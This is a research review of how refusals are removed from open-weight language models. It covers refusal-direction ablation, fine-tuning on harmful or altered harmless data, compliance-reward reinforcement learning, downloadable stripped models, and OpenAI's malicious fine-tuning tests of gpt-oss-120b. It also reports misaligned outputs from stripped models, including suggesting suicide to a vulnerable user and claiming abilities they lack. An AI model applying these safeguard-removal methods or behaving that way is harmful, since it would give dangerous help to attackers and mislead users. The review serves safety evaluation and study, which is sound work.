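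Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five independent directions that control refusal in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven kinds of refusal, including ones where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that all refusals share a core of features, while other features shape how a particular refusal sounds. If so, the single direction found earlier was a good approximation of that core.

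In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (July 2026), Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin tested how far the approximation holds in newer and larger models. They applied the same kind of edit to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. Refusal was spread over many layers, especially in the largest models. The edit lowered the refusal rate by as much as 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3 8B, but by only 1.4 in Qwen3 14B and not at all in Mistral Large. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3 and changed by no more than 0.6 in any other model.

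Refusals on one subject can also be reduced while many refusals on other subjects remain. In Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, Hadetskyi and colleagues reduced refusals of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on their own test set. The model still refused every request for explicit content and between 44% and 88% of requests in the other categories. The result was less clear-cut on a set drawn from established benchmarks, where cybercrime refusals fell from 88% to 51%.

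The authors work for a security company that wanted a model for authorised hacking. They detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss polite evasions. The resistance of some models is also less reassuring than it seems. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can remove refusals from models such as Mistral Large, though these tools remove them across all subjects at once.

Reinforcement learning seems to shift this internal structure without deleting it. Russinovich and colleagues compared the main refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B before and after training on a single request, and found that the two sets lay about 29 degrees apart. In the original model, removing its own directions cut refusals on 42 harmful requests from 100% to 28.6%, while removing the retrained model's directions cut them only to 61.9%. This suggests that the two sets overlap only partly. The comparison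 covers one model and few requests, so the exact angle means little.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

A model that has stopped refusing may still be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the models' judgement of the request. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was widest in the later layers.

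The two behavioural tests on models trained for compliance gave conflicting results. The model that Russinovich and colleagues tested gave harmful requests lower harm ratings after the training, while Kabir and Tiganj's models judged them almost as severely as before. Russinovich and colleagues calculated each rating from the probabilities that the model gave to the ten digits. Ratings fell across the categories, and only 3% of requests got a higher one, which the researchers take as a sign that the training altered a general notion of harmfulness. But all 100 requests came from a benchmark of harmful requests, so it is hard to know whether the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or had just started rating both lower.

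In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmfulness can still be detected in a model's activations after its refusals weaken. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, such as general instructions, code and maths problems, which is known to weaken refusals by accident. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied the unchanged probe to the fine-tuned models.

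At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the models that still refused. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and they had moved further in models that complied more.

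This may explain the result of the rating test. A rating is an answer, so a change at the point where answers begin could lower the rating even if the model represented the request much as before. However, Cao and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so their result may not hold for reinforcement learning. A probe also shows only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information.

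### Honesty and values

Removing refusals could also make a model malicious. This concern comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. If rewarding compliance had the same effect, a helpful-only model would be a poor stand-in for the original model without its refusals.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had filtered refusals out of the model's training examples and then trained it with a reward for answering every query. The researchers asked it 44 questions designed to bring out malicious attitudes, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, including suggesting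 suicide to a vulnerable user, and did not amount to a general change of character. That is still a serious fault in an assistant, but it looks more like a lack of safety training than malice.

The same model did become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on deliberately wrong advice, to about the same degree as the safety-trained GPT-4o. But when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect advice, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that reinforcement learning depends more on how the model initially behaves because it works on the model's own answers. A helpful-only model therefore need not have bad values, but it may pick them up more easily in later training.

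Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found internal features that resemble characters, including a "toxic persona" feature. Misalignment increased when they strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model acquires an evil persona. They found more misalignment on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, and no general direction of misalignment shared between models. If they are right, a developer should look for side effects of compliance training mainly in responses to requests that resemble those used in training.

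The evidence on honesty is less reassuring. Kabir and Tiganj's models learned to claim abilities they lacked, though that depended on what the reward counted as compliance. Erasing the refusal direction also seems to slightly lower scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model from each of five families, and every one scored 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points lower afterwards. They point out that many of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse. The lower scores may therefore reflect a loss of caution on those subjects more than a general decline in truthfulness.

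### How thin the layer is

People often summarize these results by saying that safety training is only a thin layer over an unchanged model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most relevant evidence for this claim in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, where they asked whether safeguards remove dangerous abilities or only suppress them. They estimated a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, then compared models with and without their refusals.

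In the Llama 3 family, which runs from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the gap between the two versions widened with model size. Larger models contain more knowledge, and refusals were blocking more of it. The measure is rough because a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may not be able to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

The best evidence against the claim comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They looked for the weights a model needs to produce harmful answers and set them to zero. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, disabling 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that prevented refusal, with little loss of general ability. Disabling weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions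 for physical harm.

This separation was much weaker in models that had only been pretrained. Orgad and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the separation mostly disappeared once they blocked refusals. It began to hold up when the developers trained the model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. Safety training had therefore reorganised how the model produces harmful text, as well as teaching it when to refuse.

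The reorganisation gives little protection against someone who has the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the altered models on harmful examples, most of the ability to produce harmful answers came back, because the knowledge was still there, though some answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. The altered models could also still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Disabling the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, which is further evidence that willingness to comply and broad malice depend on different parts of a model.

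Removing refusals can reduce some abilities, but the cause may be the removal method rather than any entanglement between refusals and abilities. After Russinovich and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on one request, its score on school-level maths rose from 79% to 82%, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%. *The Jailbreak Tax* describes models trained to refuse harmless subjects such as maths, where anyone can check the answers. Fine-tuning these models to stop refusing largely preserved their accuracy, while some jailbreaks reduced it. The ability had therefore survived the refusal training, and the damage came from the method used to get round it.

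## Other ways to remove refusals, and what they cost

Training a model with a compliance reward is one of several ways to remove its refusals. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on written answers to harmful requests, fine-tune it on harmless data, or edit the weights without training. These methods differ in what they require, how many refusals they leave and how much they damage the model. A developer who tests a model with a weak method may overestimate its safety.

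### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs only a small number of harmful requests with answers already written. Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used 51 examples to fine-tune models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of requests about biological weapons. After their refusals were removed, by this or other methods, they complied with up to 95%.

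The fine-tuned models answered multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology about as accurately as before, but they got worse at writing their own answers, which a developer checking only multiple-choice scores would have missed. A separate language model typically rated their answers to 100 harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models' answers. The drop was smaller in larger models.

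In these experiments, the gap between released models and those stripped of their refusals widened with size. The researchers scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both complied with 95% of requests after losing their refusals, the smaller would score about 0.52 and the larger about 0.81. Nearly all the released versions scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Testing only the released versions would therefore suggest that danger doesn't increase with size.

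In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of fine-tuning attacks. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, some with extra defences. For each combination, they searched over 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge, by no more than 10%. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

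At least one attack brought every model above 0.74. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on harmful examples gave an average score of 0.82. Low-rank adaptation, a cheaper method that trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, reached 0.81. The most effective attack, at 0.84, was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful training examples. The differences are small, so an attacker who chooses the cheapest method loses little effectiveness.

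The limit on how much ability the model could lose mattered more. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the highest harm score without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may comply with every request and still be of little use to someone planning an attack.

Refusals were no harder to remove from the larger models. In a follow-up with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B.

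It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning works better than a well-tuned version of this attack. Feng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed more refusals than supervised fine-tuning, but their fine-tuning results varied widely with how intensively they trained the model. A search over training settings might have narrowed the difference. Hossain and colleagues could not answer this question because their nine attacks included neither reinforcement learning nor directional ablation.

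### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A model can also lose refusals by accident, as Cao and colleagues saw in most of the models they fine-tuned on harmless data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems made them substantially less safe, although harmful data reduced safety more.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a weak attack, however. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 on the StrongREJECT scale after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after the malicious attacks, even though the researchers chose the most harmful settings in both cases. Nor does fine-tuning on harmless data necessarily damage the model less. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it also lowered the quality of trivia answers.

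Researchers have proposed several reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues cite studies that attribute this to examples resembling harmful ones, unusual examples, or overlap between the fine-tuning data and the data used for safety training. Another study they cite found that general instructions weaken refusals more than data for one narrow task. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards refusals. That would fit the weaker signal of harm that Cao and colleagues measured just before the answer begins.

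Altering harmless training data can make it far more effective at removing refusals. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed ordinary training examples to weaken the link between the opening words of a refusal and the rest of it. They compared altered and unaltered examples, and the table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B handled safely on three benchmarks.

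| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 94.4% | 78.9% | 92.1% |
| After ordinary harmless data | 88.5% | 34.8% | 79.4% |
| After altered harmless data | 33.7% | 13.6% | 39.4% |

The damage from ordinary data depends heavily on the benchmark. It looks minor on AdvBench, but the safety score on Sorry-Bench fell by more than half. The altered data usually did much more harm, but Qwen2 7B's safety score on Sorry-Bench was lower after training on the ordinary data (35.7%) than after training on the altered data (47.7%).

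Across 16 models, the altered data lowered safety scores by about 50 percentage points on average, which leaves many more refusals than a compliance reward does. Guo and colleagues also did not try to preserve the models' abilities, so some of the unsafe answers may be poor. The method is a greater threat to closed models, whose owners let customers fine-tune them but screen the training data for harmful content. Someone attacking an open-weight model faces no such screening and so has no reason to avoid harmful examples. One of the three closed models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 99.6% to 54.0% on AdvBench.

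### Directional ablation

Directional ablation uses only a few hundred harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction, and needs no written answers or training. The edit usually does little damage to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ablated models answered trivia questions about as well as the originals, while fine-tuned models did noticeably worse.

The number of refusals removed is much less predictable. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each pair consisting of an older and a newer release. He applied four or five ablation methods to each model, including one that adjusts the weights more broadly instead of erasing a direction, and tested the edited models on 972 harmful requests. The lowest and highest refusal rates both came from Gemma 4 31B, which refused 0.6% of the requests after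 the broader edit and 90.1% after the simplest one. It had refused 89.3% before editing, so the simplest edit did not reduce refusals.

Refusals were not consistently harder to remove from newer models. After one method of erasing the direction, OLMo 2 32B refused 3.6% of the requests and its successor, Olmo 3.1 32B, refused 65.0%. After the broader edit, however, the older model refused 13.3% and the newer one 10.8%. In other pairs, the newer release lost about as many refusals as the older one, or more.

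These figures also depend on effort and luck. Young gave each method 100 attempts to find good settings. When he repeated the search on the two smallest models, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. Other people had also published copies of some of the same models that refused less often than his. One copy of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and one copy of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both of these copies kept their average ability to within one percentage point. If one team fails to remove a model's refusals by ablation, another may still succeed.

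Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that the type of safety training best predicts how easily refusals can be removed. Their own results weaken this suggestion, because they list the same training method for Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which responded very differently to the edit. They also noticed that ablated models complied less readily with requests that were less similar to those used to find the direction. Rewarding compliance seems to generalise more widely, even from a single request.

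Tests of ability can miss other side effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their ablated versions predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week. None of the models refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect. Across 21,600 predictions, the ablated versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points respectively, but were no better at picking shares. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen.

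Both ablated models came from the same outside producer, so the shifts may partly reflect that producer's methods. Still, the shifts mean that an ablated model differs from the original in more than its refusals. A developer who uses one to measure a dangerous ability that involves planning or judgement could be measuring a model with slightly different inclinations from the original's.

### The methods on one scale

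No published study compares every method on the same scale. Russinovich and colleagues come closest for reinforcement learning, comparing a compliance reward with directional ablation and a pruning method. Pruning removes the weights most involved in safety behaviour, which are identified by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests.

Pruning averaged 58% on a combined score for attack success and retained ability, compared with 81% for reinforcement learning and 69% for directional ablation. Reinforcement learning was also more consistent from model to model. However, methods with different effects can get the same score. A method that makes a model comply with 90% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its ability scores 81%, and so does one that achieves 81% compliance with no loss of ability.

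The comparison favours reinforcement learning because Russinovich and colleagues tuned their own method for each model family, but for ablation they used copies that other people had published, which vary in quality. They also could not run the pruning method on several of the fifteen models, so its average covers a different set of models, which may be easier or harder.

The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b show how much the ranking depends on the benchmark. Each figure is an attack success rate.

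| Benchmark | Reward, many requests | Reward, one request | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 87% | 96% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 77% | 91% | 96% |
| Sorry-Bench | 91% | 93% | 70% |
| StrongREJECT | 61% | 46% | 18% |

Ablation did best on the first three benchmarks, averaging 97%, but it averaged only 44% on the other two, well behind both forms of reinforcement learning. It would therefore have looked like the best choice in a study that used only the first three benchmarks, and nearly useless in one that used only StrongREJECT.

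The methods differed less in how much they damaged gpt-oss-20b. Ablation lowered its score for following precise instructions from 69% to 66%. Reinforcement learning on many requests lowered it to 67%, a much smaller drop than training on one request had caused. Ablation did worst on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, lowering the score from 55% to 48%.

### Why graders and benchmarks disagree

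Part of the disagreement comes from what each grader counts as a refusal. The simplest graders search an answer for stock refusal phrases. Young compared such a grader with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, on the same answers from 42 ablated models. When the phrase search covered whole answers, it counted 39.9% as refusals, while WildGuard counted 31.5%. Long answers often end with warnings or disclaimers that match the stock phrases even though the model has given the requested help.

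Limiting the search to the beginning of each answer brought the two graders' averages together, but their results for individual models still differed by 7 percentage points on average, with neither grader consistently higher. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.73 on the original models to about 0.4 after ablation, while two language-model graders agreed at 0.82. Ablation had apparently changed how the models phrased their answers, as well as how often they refused. No person checked the answers, so it isn't certain which grader was right.

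An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In the larger models that Young tested, another grader found harm in only 75% of the answers that WildGuard had not counted as refusals. The rest may have been vague, evasive or wrong. A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 10% can therefore overstate how much harmful help the model has begun to give.

Graders that also score the quality of answers can detect differences unrelated to refusals. Hossain and colleagues attacked the base and instruction-trained versions of the Llama 3 models to remove their refusals. Afterward, both versions refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained models got higher harm scores because their answers were better.

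An attack's measured effect also depends on which requests the test uses. Hossain and colleagues measured how much tampering raised scores on StrongREJECT and three other safety tests. The increases on StrongREJECT correlated with those on the other tests at 0.54 to 0.71. An attack that scores well on one test will usually do fairly well on another, but the ranking of similar attacks may change. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a gap of a few points between two methods is very weak evidence that one is stronger.

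### The cost for the largest models

Ablation takes little computing time, even for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues used about 600 processor-hours for all 24 models, on servers with eight high-end Nvidia processors each. That total covers several edit strengths for every model, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. At an assumed rental price of five dollars per processor-hour, computing for the whole study would have cost about 3,000 dollars.

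The price does not include the researchers' labour. They wanted to remove only refusals about cybersecurity, but early versions of their set of requests removed refusals on every subject, so they revised it several times. An attacker who wants to remove all refusals would not have that problem. Hadetskyi and colleagues mention public versions of Kimi K2 that already refuse only 0% to 20% of requests across all subjects.

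Fine-tuning needs more hardware because training a model takes much more memory than running it. The software that Dombrowski and colleagues built can remove refusals from models with up to about 300 billion parameters on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors. For Llama 3.1 405B, they had to write separate code and train a compressed version of the model, which they could not then ablate. A well-funded group could rent more machines, so this mainly limits small teams.

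Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating several answers to every request and having a second model grade them. This cost is minor for small models, but the academic studies of compliance rewards stop at about 20 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the cost for the largest open-weight models.

Someone who removes refusals from a very large model still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K2's files take up more than 1.1 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. This limits who can run such a model privately, but one person with a suitable server could make it available to many others.

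### Ready-made stripped models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already stripped. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on one large hosting platform between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were the most common, making up 41% of the collection.

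Production of stripped models rose sharply when ablation became automatic. Until late 2025, ablating a model required understanding its internal structure. A free program then reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most producers had published only one model.

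These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the files and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 stripped models on the same platform by March 2025, apparently including copies. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the news outlet *Transformer* that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safeguards removed in July 2026. All the totals are in the thousands, but they don't form a trend because the studies define and count the models differently.

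Moderation has had little effect on this supply. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the platform had flagged only 16.5% of the stripped models as breaking its content policy. Removing a model from its original page doesn't remove the copies that other people keep under separate accounts and on other services. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from the platform, but 10a Labs reports that versions of them continued to circulate. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against the largest distributors would probably reduce the supply more than acting against the many people who make the originals.

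10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended stripped models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The others, including general chatbots and security testing tools, could have legitimate or harmful uses.

Ready-made models vary in quality. An earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, well below the best results in the research literature. Fafuła had to repeat part of his experiment because one downloaded model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. However, the best public copies were more thoroughly stripped than the versions Young made himself. An attacker who tries several models can therefore find one that is better than average without knowing how to remove refusals.

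## What OpenAI found when it attacked its own open model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them. The academic studies of compliance rewards mostly measured how much less often models refused. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also measured the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity after it had stopped refusing and received further training in those fields. OpenAI considered their results when deciding to release the weights.

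In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the model's release without setting a new date, so that staff could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, explained the extra care by saying "This one can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

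Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues consider these refusal rates useful but object that they apply only to the released version of a model. They call their own method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

### The level of danger in question

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the dangers that the company tests for before a release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It focuses on disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of such harm through an existing route, and reaches the next level, Critical,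 if it creates a new kind of threat.

In biology, a model has High capability if it gives a novice with a basic technical background in a relevant field meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. In cybersecurity, a model has High capability if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

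OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability. Few safeguards still work after the weights are public, so OpenAI would have found it very hard to justify releasing gpt-oss if its own team had trained the model to that level.

Wallace and colleagues did not attempt malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement. They considered the model far from High capability in that area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this. OpenAI tested the released model and a version without refusals on software engineering and AI research tasks, and neither came close to the High threshold.

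### The imagined attacker

The attacker in the study is technically skilled, understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning and can collect training data in a dangerous field. This attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, so the attack has to start from the published weights.

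At an assumed price of five dollars per processor-hour, the 2.1 million hours OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about 10.5 million dollars. The attacker could spend at least a tenth of that on modifying the model, which is a generous budget given that the academic teams removed refusals from small models in less than an hour.

Wallace and colleagues went beyond the imagined attacker's resources by using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, along with some of the company's internal data. They note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of these datasets, which makes the result more useful as an upper estimate of what a novice could get from the model.

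An attacker of this kind doesn't need to intend harm at every step. Biology and cybersecurity skills have both harmful and legitimate uses, so training a model for ordinary science or security work could also make it more dangerous.

The team worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, set to its highest reasoning effort. They did not modify the smaller, less capable gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b with extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so the team expected to improve particular skills but not to raise its general ability much.

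### Removing refusals and adding skills

One of the attack's two parts was anti-refusal training, further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with requests. With minor changes to the settings, it reduced the refusal rate to nearly 0% and preserved the model's performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent, a closed model that can carry out tasks on a computer.

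The other part, domain training, was meant to raise the model's ability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for solving problems in the field and let it use tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. They trained a separate model for each field. The biology run also included the anti-refusal data, so that model lost its refusals as it gained new skills.

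The researchers also tested a version that had received only anti-refusal training. Comparing the versions helps separate abilities that refusals had hidden from those that the domain training added. Almost anyone with the weights can access the hidden abilities, given how cheaply other teams have removed refusals, but adding new ones takes data, expertise and money.

Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their method and did not release the modified models. This gives attackers less help, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from repeating the experiment exactly.

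### Biology

For biology, the team combined public and internal question sets with data for training a model to search the web. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team created extra training material for that skill.

OpenAI then gave the model four internal tests. It compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of its own closed model, o3. The helpful-only o3 stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. Biologists with doctorates provided the human baselines.

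| Type of test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological risk | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Specialist practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
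| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

The baselines don't all measure the same thing. The 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, which every model exceeded. The 36.4% is an 80th-percentile score. The paper describes the 54% as an 80th-percentile score too, but OpenAI's model card calls it a consensus score and gives a median of 42%. The models scored below both the 54% and the 42%.

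The released model scored 0 on the long written answers because it refused to give any, while its modified version beat the experts. A developer who tested only the released model would have recorded no ability on the one internal test where the model could outperform experts. This was also the only one of the four tests that caused many refusals, because the other three consist mostly of harmless questions about laboratory work.

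Removing refusals therefore could not explain much of the change on those three tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the web browser. OpenAI had also trained the original gpt-oss to use a browser, though less intensively. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably get a good part of the improvement by removing the refusals and connecting the model to the web.

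The targeted training on protocols was less successful. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding out why an experiment had failed, both on published protocols and on a new test called TroubleshootingBench. For that test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online and introduced mistakes into them, so a model could not score well by recalling the answers from training or looking them up. The test contains 52 protocols, and 12 experts with doctorates set the baseline by answering one question on each.

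The modified model was good at answering written questions about biology, including harmful ones, and OpenAI's case that it fell short of High capability relied heavily on its trouble with protocols. One outside reviewer recommended leaving the test on published protocols out of the assessment because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test measured the same skill. The model also handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on images.

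Using more computing power on each question did not help much. The researchers had several copies of the model answer the same multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer, but accuracy didn't improve.

### SecureBio's tests and the open-weight rivals

The non-profit SecureBio contributed four more tests, on handling pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology problems and rare expert knowledge. On average across these tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

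The claim that the modified model was weaker than o3 comes mainly from OpenAI's internal tests. SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included longer tasks and attempts by people to draw out dangerous answers, offers some support because it placed the modified model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. The two models were close enough in biology that their order depended on the test.

Comparisons with other open-weight models are harder to interpret because the testing conditions differed. In the internal tests, Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser but tested the other open-weight models without one. They also didn't train those models for biology, although they used jailbreaks to get past refusals. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models.

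The unequal treatment probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the danger from existing open-weight models. A rival that matches a specially trained gpt-oss without any special training of its own would probably do even better with the same help. Wallace and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the released gpt-oss without a browser, and found that on most tests at least one open-weight model already scored at or near its level.

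The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where both the original and the modified gpt-oss did significantly better than the rivals. The researchers designed the test to prevent models from relying on published answers, so this lead is harder to dismiss than a small difference on an older test. But even o3, which scored highest, fell below the expert baseline.

### Cybersecurity

The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which contestants exploit a deliberately weakened program or system to find hidden text. The challenges came from high-school and university competitions, plus some of unrated difficulty. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

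The model could search the web and use a terminal with standard security tools. Since people often publish solutions to old competitions, the team blocked sites that contained them and any page that included the hidden text. They did not see the model cheat through the browser.

A challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. On the professional challenges, the modified model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It also scored below o3, by 3 percentage points in OpenAI's model card.

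A harder test used five simulated computer networks, four of which OpenAI rated easy and one medium. The model had to work out a plan, find several weaknesses and use them in sequence. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. In the model card, which reports results for the final version of gpt-oss, no model solved a network even with hints.

Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for these tests, but they expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges. A score of 0% is good evidence that the models could not run such an operation alone. But it can't be used to compare them, because the extra training could have brought gpt-oss closer to solving a network without raising the score.

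The team also tried to improve the results by fine-tuning the model on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and by having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method raised scores by more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on the professional challenges:

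chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent. If α is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each additional attempt adds less.

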